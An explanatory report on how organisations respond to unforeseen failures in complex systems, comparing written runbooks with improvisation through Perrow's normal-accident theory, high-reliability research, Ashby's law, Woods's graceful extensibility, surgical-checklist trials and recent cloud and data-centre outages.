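# Runbooks and improvisation in the response to unexpected failures of complex systems

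## What are runbooks and improvisation, and what makes a failure unexpected?

Organisations that run complex technology, from airliners and nuclear reactors to websites and AI models, write procedures in advance for their staff to follow when something breaks. Software engineers call such a procedure a runbook. It gives the steps to take when a particular failure or symptom appears. Nobody can write a runbook for every failure. When none fits, the staff have to improvise, which means devising a response while carrying it out, with the people, tools and knowledge at hand.

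How much an organisation relies on runbooks or on improvisation affects how it hires, trains and delegates, and most organisations use some of both. This report covers the response to failures, not their prevention. Good design, testing and maintenance make failures rarer, but responders still have to limit the damage from those that occur.

### Runbooks and their relatives

A runbook is a documented process for reaching a specific outcome, according to *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures*, which Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes for engineers who run services on its machines. In its simplest form, it is a checklist. AWS also uses the word for routine jobs, such as releasing new software, but the runbooks that matter in an emergency are those written with a failure in mind. Besides the steps, AWS recommends that each runbook list the tools and permissions the job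 needs, what to do if a step goes wrong, and whom to call. The contact gives responders someone to turn to if the steps do not work.

A checklist is the simplest form, a list of things to do or confirm for readers who already know how to do them. Nuclear plants and data centres have emergency operating procedures, which cover dangerous conditions of the plant and often branch according to what the instruments show. AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* describes a playbook as a guide to finding out what is wrong. If the investigation finds a cause, the playbook points to the runbook that deals with it; if not, the playbook should contain a plan for escalation, meaning a call to someone more senior or more expert. However, Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that many teams use "playbook" and "runbook" interchangeably, and that Google's books on running large services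 use "playbook" for the guide to a single alert, roughly what AWS would call a runbook.

How much a runbook leaves the responder to decide matters more than what it is called. At one extreme, it is a fixed sequence of steps and checks. At the other, it is a menu of permitted actions that the responder may take in any order without asking anyone. The menu might include generic mitigations, which are prepared actions that limit many kinds of failure without a diagnosis. One example is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version believed to be sound. A responder working from a menu is following a written document but making most of the decisions herself, so the border between following a runbook and improvising is not sharp.

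### What counts as improvisation

In 1998, the management scholars Christine Moorman and Anne Miner defined improvisation by how close together in time people plan an action and carry it out. *Resilience, Adaptation and Improvisation* (Grøtan, Størseth and colleagues, 2008) adopts this idea. On this view, improvisation comes in degrees. A team improvises if it works out the second step of a repair while performing the first, but not if it spends a week designing the repair before making it. Management scholars usually add that the action must be at least partly new and that people must take it deliberately, which rules out lucky accidents.

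In Surfing Complexity's *When there’s no plan for this scenario, you’ve got to improvise*, a software engineer describes coordinating the response to a fault in a large number of services. The only fix was to restart or redeploy all of them, and the company's tools could not do that in bulk. So a group met in one room, divided up the list of teams that owned the services, contacted them one by one and tracked progress in a shared spreadsheet. The spreadsheet wasn't designed for this purpose, but it was available and everybody knew how to use it.

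A quick choice among practised options is not improvisation, though it can look like it from outside. A pilot who loses an engine and picks the nearer of two suitable airports is deciding under pressure, but she has trained for this and invents nothing. Shawn Pruchnicki, an aviation researcher at Ohio State University quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, similarly distinguishes "robustness", which is responding in ways that people have been trained and equipped for, from "resilience", which is going beyond that into situations for which there may be no procedure.

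Improvisation also differs from breaking a rule for convenience. Grøtan and colleagues point out that real working conditions seldom match the ones planners assumed, so staff adjust their work to get the job done, trade some safety for efficiency and sometimes depart from the rules. A technician who skips a check because it is slow departs from a procedure that fits the situation, whereas someone improvises when the procedure does not fit or none exists. The two can be hard to tell apart in the moment, and a person in a hurry has a motive to believe that the procedure does not fit.

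Improvisation is not good in itself. According to Grøtan and colleagues, it may solve a problem, create one, or make an existing one worse.

### Complexity, coupling and the safe state

Some systems are more prone to surprises than others. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the standard vocabulary for this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, he sorts systems by two properties.

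The first property is complex interactions, in which links between parts produce sequences of events that neither designers nor operators foresaw. These are likely where parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into one another, and can only be monitored indirectly. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact in strange ways with a breakdown near the end. In a chemical plant, two such breakdowns may interact, because engineers use the waste heat of one stage to warm another, so a fault in either stage can affect the other.

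Tight coupling, the second property, is a lack of slack, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the order of steps cannot change, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare parts or people exist only where a designer put them. A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failure but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision a month later. Perrow's best-known claim is that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. The definitions do not imply this, so one can use his terms without accepting the claim.

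Complexity makes it hard for responders to see what is going on, and tight coupling gives them less time to find out, so they usually contain a failure before they repair it. Containing a failure means stopping it from spreading or doing more harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. For example, a ship's crew can contain flooding by shutting a watertight door before they find the hole.

Containment is far easier if the system has a safe state, in which people can leave it without further harm while they investigate. For a great many computer systems, that state is "off". w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) reported that a fault in the Dutch power grid knocked out the cooling at a Google data centre in July 2026, and that the company switched off its overheating equipment to prevent damage. The shutdown still disrupted customers, who lost service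 for almost fifteen hours, but the hardware could stay off without overheating until engineers were ready to deal with it.

The crew of an aircraft in flight cannot stop it while they work out what is wrong. They have to keep flying as the fuel runs down. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book from an American patient-safety website, says that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has begun, and a flight is a clear example. A nuclear reactor falls between an aircraft and a system that can be safely stopped. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the core keeps giving off heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards. How long responders have to think depends heavily on which kind of system has failed.

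### Three grades of surprise

An unexpected failure is one that no existing procedure was written for, or whose cause responders cannot at first recognise. These failures vary widely, so it helps to group them by how much somebody knew beforehand.

A known failure is the least unexpected kind. Its timing may surprise the person on duty, but the organisation has seen or imagined it before and has a procedure for it. AWS's *Operate* recommends runbooks for such "well-understood events".

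A failure can also be unexpected because known faults occur in a new combination, which is how the Three Mile Island accident began. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and Perrow argues that the operators would have easily handled any one of them. Instead, they faced all four at once, with instrument readings that were correct but misleading.

A data centre in Britain supplied a recent case on 20 October 2026. According to the incident report from Google Cloud (2026), the site had two mains feeds, and technicians had disconnected one of them for repairs. An underground cable fault then cut the other. The backup generators should have started, but their controller measured voltage on the far side of the open breaker, where the disconnected feed was still live, and so registered a healthy supply. Batteries carried the load for about seven minutes and ran out. Staff tried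 to switch the load remotely, and the same false reading blocked them. They then moved the site by hand to a standby supply, which restored power almost an hour after the batteries had failed. Maintenance, cable faults and badly configured controllers are all ordinary troubles in a data centre. What nobody had worked through was this controller during this repair at the moment of that cable fault. (The manual transfer was arguably not improvisation at all, since the standby connection existed for such emergencies.)

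There are too many combinations of faults to write a procedure for each. Fifty known faults make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. In *From threat and error management to resilience*, Dekker similarly argues that nobody can prepare airline crews for every permutation of a problem, so training has to give confidence that they will cope with ones their instructors never thought of.

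The most severe grade is a failure outside the designers' understanding of the system, in which the parts behave in a way that the designers did not think possible or never thought about. Three Mile Island also reached this grade. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and according to Perrow, the designers had not conceived that pockets of steam in the system could produce misleading readings. The design, the procedure and the training all rested on the same mistaken understanding of the plant, so checking one against another would not have exposed the error.

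These grades don't mark natural divisions between failures. The safety researcher Ron Westrum similarly divides events into regular, irregular and unexampled. Grøtan and colleagues object that his division may mislead by suggesting that most dangerous events repeat themselves and can be handled in a repeatable way. They argue that even small differences in context call for some adaptation. That seems right, so even a responder with a good runbook should watch for such differences. A failure can also change grade. If the three troubles that coincided in the October outage do so again, they will be a known failure, because within a week of the outage Google Cloud had rewritten the site's emergency operating procedure to include restarting the generators by hand and moving to another supply before the batteries run out, and the staff now practise it twice per shift.

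### One runbook, three failures

An invented example shows what the grades mean for the person on duty. A company runs a software service that handles card payments for several thousand shops. One night an alarm for payment timeouts goes off. The runbook for that alarm has three steps: restart the service, send a test payment, and call the database team if the test fails. The alarm is the same in each of the following cases, so the responder cannot tell at the start which one she is facing.

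In the first case the program has filled up its memory, as it does every few weeks. She restarts it, the test payment goes through, and she goes back to bed. The runbook contains the whole fix, so she does not need to know anything about the memory fault. It also gives her permission to restart a live payment system at three in the morning without waking a manager.

In the second case the memory is full again, but colleagues have taken the standby database down for maintenance. The payment service reads its list of shops from that database when it starts, then relies on a copy in its own memory. A second runbook covers a missing standby database and instructs responders to leave the payment service running, because the copy is enough. Each runbook is correct on its own, but with both faults present, the restart wipes the copy and the service cannot come back up because it has nowhere to read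 the list from. The responder's test payment fails, and neither runbook covers the two faults together. She can see the problem if she reads the runbooks side by side. The maintenance instructions may well contain the command she needs to point the service at the main database, but she has to work out the order of the steps herself.

In the third case the restart appears to work. But the shops' tills have stored every payment that the service failed to confirm, and they resend them all as soon as it answers. The payments enter a queue, a waiting line for messages between programs. Refunds and fraud checks also pass through this queue, although the designers believed that only the payment service used it. When the queue fills up, refunds and fraud checks stall, and the test payment fails. The responder naturally concludes that the restart did not work and restarts the service again, so the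 tills send another wave of payments.

Here the written step does harm, and repeating it spreads the outage. The rest of the runbook is still useful, including the telephone number, the commands for stopping the service, and the test payment, whose failure is her best evidence that the page does not fit the problem. If she stops the service and leaves it stopped, the shops cannot take cards, but refunds and fraud checks can recover once the queue drains. She has then reached a safe state without understanding the cause. She and the people she calls will have to invent a way to bring the service back, perhaps by letting the tills reconnect a few hundred at a time.

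This happened during a Google outage in June 2025. Engineers had a fix in place after 40 minutes, but in some locations the restarting programs all turned to the same underlying infrastructure at once and overloaded it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google called this a "herd effect" and that clearing it took another two hours and 40 minutes, during which engineers slowed the restarts and sent traffic elsewhere. Programmers have a well-known remedy, which is to make each program wait a random and growing interval before it tries again, but the affected system lacked it. The effect was therefore unexpected in that system even though the profession already understood it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) offers the guess that testing had not caught the problem because a system hardly ever runs in the condition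 that follows a mass restart, so ordinary tests do not exercise it.

A similar failure occurred at AWS that October. After a database failure, the software that tracks the company's physical servers had to re-register a huge number of them at once. Each registration took so long that it expired before completion and went back into the queue, so the software made no progress. There was "no established operational recovery procedure", according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). The engineers cautiously tried several things. Nearly two hours after the database had recovered, they held back incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. A little over an hour later, every server was registered again. The successful response included a restart, the action that does the damage in the invented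 case, but the engineers reduced the flow of new work first.

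## Can organisations contain failures they did not foresee?

The AWS engineers emptied their queues without a procedure, so organisations can contain some failures they did not foresee. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether they can do so dependably. Charles Perrow claimed in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems organisations will eventually fail to contain one, however hard they try, because those systems need two incompatible ways of organising. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that a few organisations already contain such failures dependably.

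### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow argues that where interactions are complex, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unforeseen combination of small faults, so they need the freedom to act on what they find. Instructions from above are of limited use because the people who wrote them did not foresee the combination either.

Perrow concludes that a tightly coupled system, by contrast, needs central control, because only the top levels have a complete view of the system. An operator who tries something on his own may quickly upset a part of the plant that he cannot see. Since the centre has no time to explain its instructions, staff have to carry out drilled responses at once.

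Either property alone is manageable. The managers of a dam can keep control at the centre, and a university can let its departments decide for themselves. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators have to use their own judgement and also follow orders without hesitation, possibly within the same few minutes. Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to arrange for both. He found that most risky systems erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to favour, though he grants that immediate central responses had advantages. He saw no solution except to redesign the technology, which would make it much less efficient, or to abandon it where a catastrophe would be bad enough.

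On this account, extra safeguards do not solve the problem, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber seal to back up the first. Having a backup helped persuade managers that it was safe to launch in cold weather, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

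Perrow's argument depends on the assumptions that the people who understand the fault are not the people who see the whole system, and that one decision needs both kinds of knowledge. By his own account, the insight that may have saved the rest of the core at Three Mile Island came from someone who arrived about two hours into the accident, which suggests that neither rank nor closeness to the equipment guarantees understanding. If an organisation can also leave some decisions to operators and keep others at the centre, local and central control are more compatible than he supposed.

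### High-reliability organisations

The Berkeley researchers thought they had seen organisations contain failures they did not foresee. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than would be expected in their conditions. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on flight operations aboard American aircraft carriers, where the crews were young and almost everyone left their ship within about forty months.

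An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flying at once, without asking a superior. Nobody punished him for being wrong. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and went to a superior only when they could not agree. The ship had many written rules, which the researchers called "the book of historical errors". The manuals ruled out actions that had gone badly before but gave little guidance on making the whole ship work well, which the crew learned through constant training at sea. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks.

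The crews also checked one another's work constantly. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen in while others set the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These took about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rochlin and colleagues estimate that serious setting errors occurred across the fleet about once in a million settings. At that rate, an average carrier would have a 37% chance of making no serious errors in a million settings. The fleet's rate is still impressive, but a wrong setting is a well-known danger with a well-known check, so the rate is little evidence of how the same crew would handle a failure that nobody had imagined.

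In 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini answered Perrow more directly. The organisations they studied kept their hierarchy for routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions moved to the people with the relevant experience, whatever their rank. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reports that the Berkeley group called this pattern "nested authority". Such an organisation is centralised at some times and decentralised at others, which partly meets Perrow's objection, but his dilemma concerns moments when operators need both at once. Someone also has to notice when to switch, which is hard when the failure looks like routine trouble.

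Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned from structure to habits of mind in 1999, and proposed five that effective organisations of this type share:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat any lapse or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong elsewhere too. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although his report grounded all the aircraft.
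- Reluctance to simplify: they resist the first neat explanation, and managers help by rotating jobs and hiring people with unusual backgrounds.
- Sensitivity to operations: they work at keeping a shared picture of what is happening now.
- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain errors as well as to prevent them, and support improvisation.
- Deference to expertise: they let a decision pass to whoever knows most about the problem.

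Weick and his co-authors argued that these habits address the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow. People who look for trouble and doubt easy explanations understand more of the complexity, and people who are willing to interrupt a process loosen its coupling.

### Objections to both sides

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate because the interests of rival groups made training ineffective and often kept people from learning from accidents, and safety gave way to production pressure and "macho" values. This is a serious objection, because the five habits require people to report bad news that may hurt their own unit. But Perrow is not a neutral source. Leveson and colleagues observe that one could read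 Sagan's near misses as luck or as proof of a robust system, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. Against Perrow, they argue that accident rates do not match his chart of industries. Airliners rarely crash, though he places aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and mining has a terrible accident history despite sitting fairly low on the chart. They are wrong to cite chemical plants as a further example on the grounds that he ranks manufacturing low. Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, so their high accident rate supports his argument.

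Perrow also has a defence on mining. He distinguishes system accidents, which arise from unforeseen interactions, from the far more common accidents in which a component fails. Mining accidents are mostly component failures, so the industry's total accident rate does not bear on his theory. But the distinction is hard to apply. Perrow denies that Bhopal and Chernobyl were true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both, whereas Rochlin and colleagues had listed both as examples of his theory. If informed researchers disagree about which accidents qualify, counting them will not do much to test the theory. Perrow also admitted in a note in his book, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that he may have judged how complex and coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, which would have made his chart almost certain to fit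 the accident record.

Leveson and colleagues criticise the high-reliability researchers just as strongly, for picking organisations with good records and then looking at what they did. Other organisations may have done the same things and still had accidents. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte accepted in 1996 that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient. Karlene Roberts, another founder, acknowledges in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original studies covered subunits, which were not necessarily representative of the larger organisations.

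These organisations also probably never faced Perrow's dilemma. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the organisations they studied had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their operations. Unexpected failures happen where that knowledge runs out, so this last point is the strongest objection to using the theory as a guide to them.

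Leveson and colleagues note that the low-ranking sailors who can stop flight operations may make such decisions in one direction only: they can abort a landing, which moves the aircraft towards a safe state. They do not need to know what the rest of the ship is doing. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing to avoid a danger on the runway may climb into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Where no local action is reliably safe, Leveson and colleagues want operators either to have information about the whole system or to follow emergency procedures designed with the whole system in mind. Operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and frequently caused them, and usually nobody can tell beforehand which will happen.

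Perrow's dilemma seems to apply only when people on the spot cannot reach a safe state without interfering with something else. This includes the airliner and a reactor that needs cooling after the operators have stopped it, but not the payment example, where the responder could reach a safe state by stopping her service.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Perrow's strongest claim, that an accident will happen eventually, cannot be refuted, because no accident-free period is long enough to rule out a later accident. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness if its supporters stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has a disaster.

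Each side has a weaker, testable claim. If Perrow is right, plants with complex and tightly coupled designs should suffer more failures from unforeseen interactions than other plants with similar hazards, even when they are well run. If the high-reliability researchers are right, then among plants of the same design, those with the five habits should stop more failures before they do harm. Both claims could be true. To test them, researchers would have to rate the designs and habits without knowing the accident records, and include plants that had the supposed causes of an accident but no accident. Perrow complains that investigators never look at such plants.

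The study would also have to count near misses, since disasters are too rare. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, and over several decades only one did. But the American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential and happened to lack the other conditions for a disaster, such as people nearby. Those 17 releases would be a start towards comparing plants, which is impossible with only one disaster.

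Simulators offer a more direct test of the dilemma. Experimenters could give similar crews the same unfamiliar fault and vary whether operators may depart from central instructions and whether that permission changes as the pace rises. Perrow would have to predict poor results under every arrangement. If crews whose permission changed with the pace did consistently well on complex and tightly coupled plants, he would be wrong on the main question here, which is whether any arrangement can work.

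### Anticipation and resilience

An organisation has a limited budget, and neither theory covers how to divide it between foreseeing failures and coping with them. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took up this question in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which is the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to recover. Writing a runbook for a full database is mostly anticipation, while keeping a skilled engineer with time to spare is mostly resilience.

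Wildavsky's answer depends on whether people can predict the danger and whether they know what to do about it. Anticipation makes sense when both conditions hold. When either is missing, people should put more into general resources, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity, that will be useful against many dangers. When both are missing, they should rely mainly on resilience, because they would otherwise spend most of the budget on dangers that never occur. But a system can recover only if it survives the initial failure, so even a very unlikely failure may deserve its own plan if it could destroy the system.

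His advice could be wrong, because organisations in unpredictable fields might do better with many specific plans than with general reserves. A fair test needs a measure of predictability from before the event, since almost any failure looks predictable afterwards.

In his foreword to Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, Eric Marsden explains a related distinction that French safety specialists draw. *Sécurité réglée*, or safety by rules, comes from careful design and compliance with procedures. *Sécurité gérée*, or "managed safety", comes from the expertise of front-line staff in handling unexpected situations. Le Coze argues in the same volume that safety needs both. Rules have saved a great many lives, and people often improve them after a disaster. In 1842 a train caught fire at Meudon after staff had locked the carriage doors, as was the practice,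 and many of the 55 people who died could not get out. The railways then stopped locking the doors, which gave passengers a chance to respond for themselves in an emergency.

The French distinction only names two sources of safety, so no predictions follow from it. It would become a theory if someone added a claim that could prove false, for example that staff who spend years only following procedures become worse at handling surprises.

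### How much can a finite set of runbooks cover?

In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a mathematical limit on control, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states or actions. Suppose that *D* different disturbances can hit a system, that a responder has *R* different responses, and that any given response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. Then there will be at least *D*/*R* different outcomes, however well she chooses, because at least one response has to serve *D*/*R* or more disturbances, and each of those leads to its own outcome. To reduce that minimum, she needs more responses.

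The fifty known faults mentioned earlier form 1,225 pairs. If a team has fifty runbooks, uses each only as a whole, and will accept only one outcome, each runbook can work for at most one pair, so the team can handle at most 50 of the 1,225 pairs, or about 4%.

One response can often handle many different disturbances. A rollback, for example, may cover hundreds of failures. Responders can also take runbooks apart and recombine the steps. Ten steps can form 720 different sequences of three, without repeating a step. Responders who improvise can draw on these sequences, but most will be useless or harmful, and Ashby's law gives no method for finding the good ones. Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances that reach the responder, as air traffic controllers do when they keep aircraft far apart.

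The law is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it, but a claim about how a particular system meets the law's conditions can be wrong. If one team may use only whole runbooks, another may rearrange the steps, and both contain new combinations of faults equally well, then the runbooks are more general than the calculation assumes.

### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, an American researcher on how people and machines cope with breakdowns, bases his theory of graceful extensibility (2018) on two assumptions, which *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) sets out: resources are always finite, and change never stops. Because resources are finite, every such supply of responses has a limit, and so there is a limit to what any system can handle. Nobody can set that limit in the right place once and for all, because change never stops. In an interview, Increment's *Dr. David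 D. Woods*, he compares the limit to an envelope whose boundaries move, and sooner or later something will happen outside it.

A brittle system collapses suddenly when events go beyond what it normally handles. Graceful extensibility is the capacity to stretch instead. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) applies the idea to software. When an entirely new failure occurs, the operators work out what to do and change the system until it functions again, so the software and its operators together are not brittle, even if the software alone is.

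Woods (2018), in a guide to resilience for the risk-governance organisation IRGC, says that adapting can mean continuing with the plan, provided that people keep checking whether it still fits. The ability to change course has to exist before people need it, so an organisation has to set aside resources for it in ordinary times. The carriers did this by running units below full capacity, so that one unit could take over another's work without being overwhelmed.

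Every system adapts to some extent, so adaptability alone would be a weak test of resilience. *Human and Organizational Contribution to Resilience* (Størseth, Tinmannsvik et al., 2009) explains that Woods uses the word "resilience" only for coping with disturbances that fall outside the organisation's model of itself and that its procedures do not cover. His theory is therefore the one most directly concerned with unexpected failures.

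The theory of graceful extensibility is also the hardest to test in its general form. According to a lecture abstract from IEEE CSS, the control-engineering society, "all adaptive systems at all scales" must possess graceful extensibility to remain viable in the long run. But one can credit any system that survives with this capacity and say that any system that collapses lacked it. A system that survives without any visible capacity may not have faced a surprise yet. Woods called his own propositions proto-theorems that need empirical testing.

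Researchers could test a narrower version of Woods's theory by measuring the capacity first. They might record how many staff and machines an organisation holds in reserve and how quickly one team can lend people to another, then run exercises with faults the staff have never seen. Under the theory, performance should decline gradually in organisations with larger reserves and sharply in the others. It would count against the theory if both collapsed equally fast, or if spending the same money on more runbooks protected organisations just as well.

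## When does following a written procedure improve the response?

Spending money on more runbooks makes sense only if responders do better with them. The clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can stage the same emergency many times on a mannequin and give a checklist to some teams and not others. The checklist usually helps, sometimes by a lot, when it was written for the kind of emergency being staged. Nuclear plants are a harder test of written procedures, because operators have to follow them even when they have misunderstood what is wrong.

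### How a procedure helps

The simplest benefit of a written procedure is that nobody has to remember the steps. Cardiac arrests may happen fairly often in a large hospital's operating rooms, but any one anaesthetist hardly ever sees one. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, cite evidence that knowledge of advanced life support can fade significantly within six months of certification. Stress also impairs attention and recall, according to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a study in emergency departments.

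In 1924 the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed hanging a poster in the operating room that listed the steps for treating a cardiac arrest, and drilling the staff in them. His proposal did not spread widely over the next 60 years, according to *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024). In the 1980s a group around David Gaba and Steve Howard in California began writing protocols for operating-room crises, which later went into binders for American veterans' hospitals. Doctors call such a collection of crisis checklists an emergency manual.

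A checklist also guards against omissions, which are easy to overlook because nothing happens when someone skips a step. And it gives a team a shared order of work. Hall, Robertson and colleagues point out in *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* (2020) that in a big hospital the people who gather around a dying patient may never have worked together. If one of them reads the steps aloud, the others know what comes next.

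Some procedures also save time by letting a team act before it has a diagnosis. When a patient's blood pressure collapses, several of the first actions are the same whatever the cause, so a checklist for low blood pressure lets the team start them while someone looks for the cause.

### The surgical-crisis trial

In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals through 106 simulated crises, such as massive bleeding, severe allergic reactions and cardiac arrest. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with a set of checklists at hand and the other half from memory. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams are unlikely to explain the result.

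Three doctors watched the recordings and marked whether the teams did each of 47 key steps taken from treatment guidelines. Every team did better with the checklists. Overall, the teams missed 6% of the steps with the checklists and 23% without them. After the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the type of crisis, and practice or fatigue during the day, the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

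Some of the lapses were serious. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that, without a checklist, it took over a minute and a half to start chest compressions on patients whose hearts had stopped pumping. Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* mentions a delay of more than ten minutes in electrically pacing a slow heart because the setting was too weak. Teams with checklists completed all seven steps for malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs.

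Small differences per step add up when a treatment needs all of its steps. If a team has a 23% chance of missing each of seven steps, it will complete all seven only about 16% of the time. At 6% per step, it will complete them about 65% of the time. (This assumes that the misses are independent. In practice, a team that misses one step is probably more likely to miss another.)

The trial has weaknesses. It counted steps rather than survivors because the patients were mannequins. Few surgeons took part, so stand-ins often took their place. The group that developed the checklists also tested them, and reviewers watching the videos could presumably see whether a team was holding one, though an outside doctor who did not know the hypothesis re-scored a random 15% of the data. These weaknesses may have inflated the difference, but it is too large and too consistent across teams for them to easily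 account for it.

Having a checklist in the room did not guarantee that people used it. Gawande and colleagues saw some participants start with the checklists and put them down in the middle of the crisis. Others asked who should read them out, and whether to use them at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. Even so, 97% of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

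### Later trials, including a failure

Hall and colleagues ran a similar trial in Australia with 21 groups of doctors and nurses and 84 simulated emergencies. Groups with a new handbook made errors on 18.8% of the key tasks, compared with 38.9% for groups without it. The groups without the handbook still had the standard national guidelines and could look things up on phones and computers. The handbook contained the same guidelines, rewritten as a single sequence of steps with no flow charts and hardly any explanation. Because the medical advice was the same, the benefit came from the layout and from having the right page to hand.

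Other trials have found smaller gains. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, 80 teams of doctors in training managed 240 emergencies, and having an aid cut the risk of missing essential steps by 9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. When the researchers counted only teams that had followed their assignment, the reduction rose to 17 points, or 28%. This suggests that the overall gain was smaller partly because some teams didn't use the aid, although teams that choose to use one may also be better in other ways. *Emergency Airway Management*, a review of aids for patients who cannot breathe, also found benefits, but the studies were few and differed widely.

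Checklists made almost no difference in a Swedish study by Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*. The researchers staged 100 emergencies at 22 primary care centres, 45 of them with checklists on large wall posters and on a board on the emergency trolley. They timed ten actions, such as giving oxygen or starting chest compressions. Only one was faster with the checklists: patients in a diabetic coma got enough sugar, or a drug that raises blood sugar, after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for making ten comparisons. If the checklists had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

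These checklists might have failed where others worked for several reasons. All of the staff had just heard a 40-minute lecture on the same treatments, so they had less need of reminders, and they got only a brief introduction to the checklists. Much of the trouble was also with equipment. Staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly on 28 of 37 occasions, for example by holding it upside down or leaving the cap on. An instruction to "give adrenaline" does not help someone who cannot work the injector. Unlike the Boston teams, the Swedish staff worked in their own rooms with their own equipment, so their result may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would get from putting up posters.

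People can also pick the wrong checklist. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two earlier simulation studies in which about a quarter of the trainees or teams picked an aid for a different condition. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* lists other reported harms, including extra workload, distraction and fixation on a mistaken idea.

In their own study, Siddiqui and colleagues let 25 senior anaesthesia trainees choose whether to use checklists in 78 simulated emergencies. The trainees used a checklist in 13 of the 29 emergencies with a specific diagnosis, but in only one of the other 49, where the available checklist was for a general problem such as low oxygen. Those who used a checklist scored higher on a six-point scale (3.0 against 2.4), but they had not been randomly assigned to use one. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have used a checklist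 only when they were already confident of the diagnosis, in which case they would probably have done better anyway.

### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

Choosing the wrong procedure was more dangerous for nuclear operators before 1979 than for doctors, who can often notice that they have the wrong checklist and switch. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and that human errors in the response made it much worse. The industry's procedures at the time were event-based, with each one written for a particular accident. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that operators had to diagnose the cause before they could choose the steps. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures were not much use if the equipment they called for was broken.

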